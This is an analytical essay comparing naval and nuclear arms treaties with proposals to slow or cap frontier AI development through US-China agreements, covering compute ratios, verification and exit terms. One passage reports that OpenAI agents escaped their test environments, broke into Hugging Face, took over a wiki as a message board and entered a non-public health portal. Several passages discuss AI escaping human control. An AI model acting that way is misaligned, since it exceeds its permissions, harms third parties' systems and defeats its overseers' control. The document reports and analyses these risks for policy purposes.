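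The Soviet Union did keep adding offensive weapons, which is good evidence against the hope that limiting defences would persuade it to stop. But the ABM Treaty did not limit those weapons, and the United States itself had wanted to keep MIRVs out of the agreement signed the same day.

Enemies have also signed treaties more often than Gray's saying suggests. Hostile states can share an interest in avoiding the cost of an arms race or in preventing others from getting a weapon. The saying is more useful as a warning against overly ambitious treaties, since rivals have usually found it easier to limit one kind of weapon or test than to agree on who should be stronger.

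### The claim that only equals sign

Mahmood (2026) writes in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that every bilateral treaty on strategic arms came either when the two sides were at overall parity or after one side had decided it could not win and was better off accepting a permanent disadvantage. He adds that no two unequal states have ever made an agreement on a critical technology that ended the leader's overall advantage or constrained the other side's development.

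Mahmood gives no source for this. It may come from *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which Chris McGuire published with the Council on Foreign Relations about five weeks earlier, but that is only a guess. McGuire had worked for the American government on arms control with Russia and AI policy towards China. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, makes a milder argument. It says that American and Soviet forces were roughly balanced and relations between the two countries were improving when they reached their agreements, while the American and Chinese arsenals are not close to parity.

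Mahmood's version is partly true because it is narrow. It covers only bilateral treaties, which excludes the naval treaties and the 1963 test ban, and most of the remaining cases come from a single rivalry after 1970. The clause about giving up is also hard to disprove, because when a weaker state signs, one can nearly always say it had decided it could not win.

The claim does not hold as a general rule about arms control. Britain gave up naval supremacy in 1922. The Soviet Union was far behind when it signed the test ban in 1963, with only 19% as many strategic warheads as the United States at the end of 1962. It was still trying to catch up, since it passed the United States in missile launchers within eight years. The treaty also constrained Soviet weapons development by ending the atmospheric tests the country had used for its largest weapons.

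Parity also depends on what one counts. In 1972 the Soviet Union had 20% more missile launchers than the United States but 36% as many warheads. The two governments could treat this as balanced because each led on one measure and both could retaliate after an attack.

Egel and Vaynman argue that arms control doesn't require parity and can preserve one side's advantage if the weaker side thinks the alternative is worse. Their examples include the Treaty of Versailles and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which restricted the Iranian programme in return for relief from sanctions. These show that unequal agreements are possible, but in neither case could the weaker side expect to overtake the leader by waiting. Germany had just lost a war, and Iran was under heavy economic pressure.

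Japan in 1922 is closer to that position, although its navy minister already doubted it could keep up. The Washington treaty and its extension in 1930 held Japan to 60% of the leader's battleship tonnage for 14 years. No other treaty in the table kept a leader's rival so far behind for so long in a weapon both sides thought decisive.

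## The American lead in AI and the 2026 debate over slowing down

The United States is ahead of China in frontier AI, but the size of the lead depends on what one measures. China's best models are a few months behind the best American ones. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, and developers need that power to build and run models. People who disagree about whether the United States can safely slow down often disagree about which of these leads matters more.

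### A lead of months

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many tests of AI models into a single scale. From 2023 to about the start of 2026, the top model on the index was always American. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were 7 months behind on average over that time, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones since January. It also found that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The top models may have improved faster than usual in early 2026, or the timing of releases may have made the gap look short.

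Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one, and the lag between them has to be estimated. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three ways to do this. Suppose American models score 150 in January and 158 in June, and a Chinese model scores 154 in September. China is three months behind if the lag is measured from the June model, eight months if it is measured from the January model, and five and a half if it is measured from the point where a straight line between the two reaches 154. The analyst prefers to fit smooth lines to the scores.

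Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. But Stanford University's AI Index had already reported 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026), so these analysts must be using different scales.

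A percentage can also make a gap look smaller than it is. A leading American model scored about 152 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2025. A gap of 8 points is only about 5% of that score, but a whole year of progress is only about 9%.

All of these comparisons use released models. American companies also have more powerful models they have not released, so the true gap may be larger. But China could close much of it quickly by stealing a model or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

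### A lead of nine to one

Avi Parrack puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. Lennart Heim estimated it at about ten to one in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025). Dan Wang gave a lower figure, about seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), and put American models six to nine months ahead.

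Such an estimate requires adding up chips of very different speeds. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of the production plans of Nvidia, the largest American designer of AI chips, and its Chinese rival Huawei. According to that analysis, Huawei would produce 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

China's total also includes foreign chips, which are harder to count. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in overseas data centres, which a count of chips inside China would miss. The American government moved to restrict such rentals in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

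National totals also overstate the advantage of any single company. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart.

In AI models, the United States today looks like Britain in 1921, ahead of a rival that could soon catch up, but in computing power it looks more like the United States of 1921, which had much more latent capacity than any other country.

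### The summer incidents and the September calls

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from their test environments at OpenAI. Parrack recounts that they broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. They also got into a non-public portal for Australian health statistics. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, and it also had to pause training and cancel a release.

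In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. They worry that AI systems will help build more capable successors, and that progress will then be too fast for people to control.

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development of frontier AI. Amodei also argued that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop but finds the claim about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing,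 energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these other factors, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

This objection is stronger when the lead is a few months than when it is large, because a few months may be too short to put a new model to military use. Anthropic, however, claims that a government could do so in weeks.

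### What the talks with China produced

The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent said the talks were successful and focused on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). In the Chinese account, the exchanges were "candid, in-depth and constructive" (Zhang, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

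President Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 and 25 September. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards and President Trump resisted curbs. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

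The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Ben Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel.

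On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

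Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The agreements so far cover how governments use AI and communicate about it, but none limits how fast anyone may develop it. The United States tightened its restrictions on chips for China three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so it was trying to extend its lead while holding talks. Bessent saw no conflict between the two. He said keeping American companies ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

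### Widening the lead before negotiating

In May 2026, four months before Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic argued for a much larger lead. It said the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by closing loopholes in export controls on chips and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. It also wanted democracies to adopt AI faster.

Anthropic's main reason is political. It expects the countries that build the most capable systems to shape the rules for using them, and it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use them for repression and military advantage. It also thinks a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies that fear losing will release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It says only 3 of the top 13 Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of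 2025.

Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but believes they will go best when the United States has a large advantage. The Pentagon wanted something similar from missile defence talks around 1970, except that Anthropic would build up the advantage before bargaining.

A lead of two years would require a large change in China's pace. Suppose China was seven months behind in May 2026. It would be 12 months behind by the end of 2028 if it progressed at about 84% of the American rate, and 24 months behind if it progressed at less than half the American rate. The lower end of Anthropic's range therefore looks much easier to reach, particularly if the American companies also slow down.

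It is also unclear whether a larger lead would make an agreement easier. If China came to believe that it could not catch up, it might accept terms that it would refuse today, as Japan did in 1922. Or it might put more effort into its own chips and wait. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage, and Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the answer. The naval treaties show that unequal powers can agree to limit arms. If only equals signed arms treaties, as Mahmood claims, widening the lead would prevent the agreement it is meant to make easier. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, which would hold back some of its competitors.

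### Pressing China to slow down too

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, by contrast, expect that China will never accept permanent second place, so they would threaten trade restrictions to make it slow down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also argues that an American slowdown would require a serious effort to get China to show restraint.

The size of the gap in computing power supports Goldstein and Salib's premise. A freeze at nine to one would hold China to about 11% of the American level. When the Soviet Union refused a freeze on missiles in 1964, it had about 20% as many launchers as the United States.

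A threat to restrict trade would work by making the race more expensive for China, so that it would accept less favorable terms. A threat can also cost less than a race, because a country does not have to carry out a threat that works.

But China has to believe the threat, and trade restrictions would hurt the United States as well. In November Bessent said the United States did not want to decouple its economy from China's and only needed to "de-risk". The two governments were also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Those plans give the United States something it could withdraw, but they also suggest it values the trade.

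Threatening to restrict chip sales gives the United States less leverage over China because it already restricts them. China has also ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy with a licence, which Bessent attributed to its efforts to build its own. The United States could still offer to relax its controls in return for limits on frontier AI, but this would shrink the advantage that Anthropic wants to protect.

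Pressure may also produce a deal that does not last, as it did with Japan and the naval ratios. If Goldstein and Salib are right that China will not accept permanent second place, a lasting deal would have to leave China some way to catch up.

### Slowing down without waiting for China

Parrack argues that the United States can slow its frontier AI research without endangering its national security, even if China does not slow down. "Pacing", as Parrack uses the term, means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that companies use for it, while continuing to sell and use AI. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer and considers only its effect on national security.

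Part of the argument for slowing down is that it may cause little delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give American companies time to protect their models from spies. Parrack thinks the current lead is of little use if China can steal it overnight.

More computing power lets a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers, but doubling it does not double the speed of research. Parrack suggests that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a rival might do research 1.9 times as fast, if their models are equally capable. This is close to a square-root rule (√3.5 ≈ 1.87).

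The table applies that rule to a company whose Chinese rival always uses one unit of computing power for research. It measures the lead in months of American progress.

| American company's computing power for research | Research speed compared with rival | Change in lead per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 0.7 | 5 months lost |
| 1 unit | 1.0 | None |
| 2 units | 1.4 | 4 months gained |
| 3.5 units | 1.9 | 6 months gained |

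On these figures, the American company could keep pace with its rival using 29% of its computing power. If it used 2 of its 3.5 units for research, it would still pull ahead and have 1.5 units left for safety and security.

Parrack adds that computing power determines how much AI a country can use, as well as how fast the country can improve it. Heim made this point earlier by comparing AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the chips available to run them. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many virtual employees as China.

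The American advantage in computing power for uses other than research could grow if China concentrated on research. If China had one unit of computing power and spent half of it on research, the United States could match that with half a unit of its nine. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. With Wang's estimate of a seven-to-one American lead, the ratio would be 13 to one.

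The record so far does not fit the rule well. If American companies had been doing research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones since 2023, their lead would have grown by about a year and a half in three years. Instead, Chinese models stayed about seven months behind on average, and by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure the gap shrank in the first half of 2026. Parrack expects computing power to matter more now that AI does more of the research, so the past may not be a reliable guide. But Chinese companies have evidently offset much of their disadvantage. Bloomberg Intelligence emphasises their efficiency, while Anthropic blames distillation and loopholes in the export controls.

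If China's progress comes mainly from copying American work, an American slowdown might shrink the American lead less than it seems, because China would have less new work to copy. A slowdown would be riskier if the progress comes mainly from efficiency, since Chinese researchers could keep improving without American help.

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. The American company's 3.5-to-one advantage would disappear if China combined four companies the size of its Chinese rival. American companies would then need to pool their resources too, which would be difficult because they compete with each other. The argument would also be weaker if export controls failed, since the nine-to-one ratio depends partly on keeping advanced chips out of China.

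### Starting with guidelines

IFP recommends a smaller first step, in which the United States would use the new dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification technology. It describes the aim as "option value", meaning governments would have the tools to impose a limit if they later decided they needed one.

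This approach would require little of either side, and much of it is close to what the two governments have already agreed to discuss. Similar groundwork would have helped in the test ban talks, where governments argued over inspections before the science was settled. The main weakness is that the approach is slow. If AI research speeds up as much as the employees who signed the July letter fear, the guidelines may come too late to matter.

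### What China says it wants

At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In that account, Xi did not propose slower AI development or a cap on computing power. A lagging power would have reason to want the leader to slow down, as the Soviet Union did when it campaigned for a test ban in the 1950s. But a cap that also applied to China could keep it from catching up, so its government may prefer a general promise of human control.

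Chinese sources disagree about whether China is catching up. China Daily emphasises that Chinese models are closing the gap and that a growing number of developers are contributing. But in the statements that Anthropic quotes, executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry that a shortage of chips will put China further behind, and one called the effect of access to American chips "huge, really huge". After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

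Anthropic chose these statements to support export controls, but they are plausible because the executives were admitting a weakness. They also bear on what China might accept, since its government has good reason to wait if it expects its models to catch up within a year or two, but more reason to negotiate soon if it expects a growing shortage of computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

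## What the treaties imply for a cap on frontier AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a fifteen-article treaty to cap frontier AI. The United States and China would lead it, though their officials have not negotiated such a cap. The researchers fear that AI far more capable than people could escape human control and cause human extinction, so they want to stop progress towards it, for decades if necessary.

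Their draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and bans any run above 10²⁴. The V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek took about three times that many. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before they began. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. The draft also bans research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient ways to train it and better AI chips.

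### What each form of limit would freeze

A fixed ratio would apply most naturally to computing power, and both sides would care a great deal about which ratio was chosen. Freezing the present ratio of about nine to one would give China worse terms than those the Soviet Union refused in 1964. The naval ratio of 5:3 held Japan back, but it would let China grow from one unit of computing power to 5.4 if the United States stopped at nine. By Parrack's square-root rule, which has not fitted the record well so far, the American advantage in research speed would then fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.3.

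The parties would also need to agree on what to count. A limit on the number of chips would not restrict their speed, much as the 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not restrict warheads. A limit on total computing power would cover speed, but someone would have to count smuggled chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The effect of an equal ceiling on training runs depends on its height. A ceiling just above the largest American runs would soon stop American developers from going further while Chinese developers built up to the same size, so China would catch up faster. Developers in both countries had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations by 2025, so a ceiling at that level would work as an activity ban, like the 1974 ban on nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent.

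A cap on frontier AI, like a test ban, would leave each side with what it had already made. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and they are right about new models. But companies could keep running existing models, and the best of those are American, so the United States would keep its lead in existing models for as long as the agreement lasted, provided nobody stole them.

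A ban on large training runs that still allowed research might favour China, whose companies have stayed close to the leaders with far less computing power. The ban would also weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model that today takes 243 times as many. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to drop below one chip within three years to stay as strict. The draft therefore bans research as well, although Scher and colleagues dislike doing so.

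Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, proposes a two-class rule modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and China would use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. China could accept this more easily than a ratio because it would join the upper class and, like the Soviet Union in 1968, would face no limit on catching up with the United States.

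The trouble is that others could reach the upper class quickly. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models and foreign developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so the shorter period has already passed. By contrast, only nine states have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

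The draft by Scher and colleagues combines several forms of limit.

| Provision | Form of limit | Closest precedent | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Equal ceiling, low enough to act as an activity ban | Limit on test yields, 1974 | Ends it for new models |
| No research into better training methods or chips | Activity ban | None close | Stops whichever side was gaining |
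| Chip-making equipment crosses borders only if both governments agree | Freeze, and so roughly a fixed ratio | Freeze on launchers, 1972 | Helps preserve it in chip production |
| No AI chips for states outside the agreement | Two-class rule | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Preserves the members' joint lead |
| American and Chinese vetoes over changes to the rules | Two-class rule, with equality at the top | Vetoes over amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Gives China an equal say |

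### What China would get

Japan accepted a limit of 60% of American tonnage partly because Article XIX stopped the United States from fortifying its western Pacific bases. The nearest equivalent in the AI draft is a provision that would normally let members sell AI chips to one another, as long as inspectors tracked the chips. The United States would therefore give up most of its present controls on sales to China.

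This could be a good trade for both sides. American companies would earn money from the sales, and monitoring would stop China from using the chips for banned training. China could run much more AI than it can now. The nine-to-one American advantage would shrink, but the United States could still block sales of the equipment China needs to make its own advanced chips. China might see the arrangement as a trap. It has ordered few of the American chips it can already buy, and under the draft a country that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters.

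Ferguson thinks China already has a strong reason to negotiate, because being behind exposes it to an American cyberattack. He contrasts this with the Soviet Union, which would not discuss limits until it had caught up. But the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946 and 1964, and both times it refused the American offer and kept building. Japan settled from behind in 1922 mainly because it could not afford to continue. Ferguson himself says fear might instead lead China to try to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it the factories that make nearly all of the most advanced chips.

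A shared danger could make China easier to satisfy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that governments signing a cap would regard the risk from AI as comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s. If both sides believed that a model could escape its developers' control, they would value winning the race less, and each would accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The naval powers negotiating in 1921 faced no such danger from their own battleships. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the danger from AI, however, so for now it would do little to bring the two sides together.

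### What would stay free

Navies turned to cruisers after 1922, and the nuclear powers tested underground after 1963. Finke expects a similar shift under a cap on computing power for training, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The research ban is meant to prevent those improvements, and inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list for medium-sized training runs.

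Even so, the draft would leave many activities unrestricted. Developers could build specialised AI for medicine, industry or self-driving cars. They could also look for better ways to prompt an old model, which might make it much more capable at some tasks without any training. Armed forces could put existing models to new uses. The country with more chips could run more copies of them, which would give the United States the advantage. China would have other strengths. Ferguson notes that it does not lag in generating electricity or in how fast it can build data centres.

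Research would be the hardest activity to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development. Governments could interview that many people and keep track of their jobs. But a small group can work on an algorithm with ordinary computers, and satellites couldn't detect that work.

### Does the leader have a substitute?

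Stockpile stewardship let the United States keep its warheads without testing them. Existing models and a large supply of chips would partly serve the same purpose under a ban on large training runs, because American companies could keep selling and using the AI they already had.

This substitute is worse for two reasons. The United States had little left to learn from nuclear tests, but AI models are still improving quickly. A lead in models is also easier to steal. A stolen warhead design is of little use without tests, while a stolen model would work as soon as the thief loaded it onto enough chips.

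Existing models might become a better substitute for newly trained ones than Scher and colleagues intended. If AI systems can do AI research, a country with nine times as many chips could run far more automated researchers without breaking the limit on training. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter, and their draft concentrates on training. They warned that checking what a running model does would be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. AI now does more of the research at leading companies, so a cap signed today would probably have to cover both training and the use of existing models.

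### Seeing a data centre and seeing what it does

Like battleships, large data centres are hard to hide. The table shows which clusters Scher and colleagues think outsiders could find, and how long each would take to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would take two years. The other times are based on the assumption that larger clusters work just as efficiently.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Could outsiders find it? |
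|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Yes, from its size and power use |

A cluster that might escape notice could therefore break the limit in under two weeks. A limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations, would be much easier to check. A run of that size would take about four months on 100,000 chips and more than three years on 10,000, so a cheater would need a site that satellites could find. But this limit would also allow much more powerful models. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced a similar choice and left out the underground tests they could not check from abroad.

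A battleship's purpose is obvious from its guns and armour, but the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, so inspectors would have to look inside the data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest installing cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some declared work to see whether the results match. They also point out that training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. A data centre with slow connections could therefore serve customers but would be little use for training.

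*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why such inspections are difficult to negotiate. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Warships are easy to recognise, so the naval powers needed no inspectors. Civil and military nuclear plants can look identical, but they are fairly isolated from other military and economic activity, so an inspector learns few other secrets. Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and AI will be used almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

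Vaynman and Volpe's other examples in the dead zone include drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons against satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The one treaty they find in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

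This is a strong argument against a treaty that limits only military AI. It is weaker against a cap on all large training runs, because inspectors would only need to distinguish training a model from running one, and large training runs from small ones. They would not need to know what the model was for. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so their cases do not directly test a limit on chips.

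A technology can also leave the dead zone or, as rockets did, become easier to check. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the 1964 missile freeze failed largely because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and missiles. By the early 1970s, its missiles were in silos, and its space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States then stopped demanding inspections. Data centres wired only for running models might similarly be easier to check, as long as nobody could quickly change the cables.

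Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful about inspection. The strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans have no known major failures, although weaker early systems missed secret programmes. Baker argues that the main foreseeable difficulties in verifying limits on AI would be no worse than those in nuclear arms control, if engineers first develop secure ways to check chips without exposing what is on them.

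The record of known violations leaves out any that were never discovered. Chips with the necessary security features were also not yet available in 2025. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that chips able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen no significant progress.

Even perfect chip monitoring would measure only the size of a training run. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No instrument can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one in this way. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they count computing operations because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able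 to do before it is trained.

### Proving that nobody is cheating

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that solving one of these verification problems can make another worse. Restricting what inspectors see protects secrets but leaves doubt about cheating. Better AI tools would help inspectors spot violations, but also infer other things from the same records. Domestic opponents of the treaty could cite any remaining doubt to demand more inspection.

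The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year. Suppose American intelligence had a list of 200 suspicious buildings in China, one of which hid a cluster. Inspecting 20 of them at random would give a 10% chance of finding it. Good intelligence or a whistleblower could greatly improve those odds, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. But however many buildings inspectors found empty, a cluster could still be hidden somewhere else.

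Each of these inspections also needs the agreement of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, the treaty would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch refused to allow a veto over punishment in 1946 to avoid much the same problem. The two countries would still have their own intelligence, and the treaty's technical staff would share everything they learned with both.

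Daley examines a more modest agreement with no cap, in which both countries would declare very large training runs in advance and let monitors confirm them. This would reduce the risk of surprise. It would appeal to governments that expected the race to continue. But a leader that expected a short lead to give it permanent dominance would not want to warn its rival.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they can build. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which was a step in that direction. Other states can often see the effects of an action without inspecting the software behind it, but they find out only after the damage is done. That would be too late if the danger came from training the model.

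### Firms, published models and other holdouts

France and China stayed out of the 1963 test ban, and each needed years of its own work to build a modern arsenal. Holdouts could move faster in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

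Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz worry that companies competing with one another will give too little weight to national interests. But governments have brought private industry under a treaty before. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with it.

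Published models are a newer problem. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can take them back. The draft therefore lets people keep using these models and limits only how much further they may train them.

The supply of chips is much easier to control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty as a state, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

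If a state outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived even though the superpowers tolerated several new nuclear states. Even one violator could be catastrophic, according to the draft, so the agreement would need much more consistent enforcement than the nuclear powers managed.

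In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel gives them a clearer reason to cooperate than a cap does, but it would not slow frontier research.

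### How a cap would end

Finke reviewed eight sets of agreements, including the Washington treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. Their termination provisions mostly covered how a dissatisfied country could leave.

An AI cap needs conditions for relaxing it, because governments would be giving up large economic benefits for as long as it lasted. But nobody knows how to write them yet. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and broad agreement among experts that the methods work. Finke proposes a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

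The earlier treaties suggest two problems with setting a fixed date for the cap to end. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected this would prepare for that moment, as Japan did when it timed new warships for 1937. The date would also give the most influence to the side more prepared to race again. If China had built up its chip industry by year five, it could demand better terms, as Japan did in 1934.

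Finke would let a country leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. New START required three months' notice and the original START treaty required six. The four months are based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so if an outside state began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But members would still have their own chips, and a country that secretly began a training run on 100,000 H100s when it gave notice could exceed the limit a thousandfold before the four months were over.

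Scher and colleagues want a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that time. They found no earlier treaty that went so far. This might be enforceable against a small country, but neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to comply. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's data centres by remote control. Businesses and hospitals that relied on AI would then depend on a rival government's restraint.

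They accept that leaving the chips in place makes a fast breakout possible. If the parties destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

### How far the precedents apply

Most contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control suits advanced AI poorly, and there are good reasons to agree. The most important seem to be three ways AI differs from warships and warheads.

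Copying a model costs very little, whereas a country that stole the plans of a battleship in 1921 still needed a shipyard and several years to build it. A treaty can therefore preserve a lead in models only as long as companies can keep their model files from being stolen. Chips are harder to copy, so a leader that wants to lock in an advantage has more reason to protect its lead in computing power than its lead in models.

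AI also has much more civilian value than the weapons these treaties limited. Few people outside the shipyards lost income when the powers scrapped their battleships, and nuclear tests had almost no commercial use. Civil nuclear energy is a closer comparison, but it is a narrow industry, while companies and governments can use AI in nearly every kind of work. A cap on AI would therefore have many more opponents, and its supporters would have to show them that the danger justified the lost benefits.

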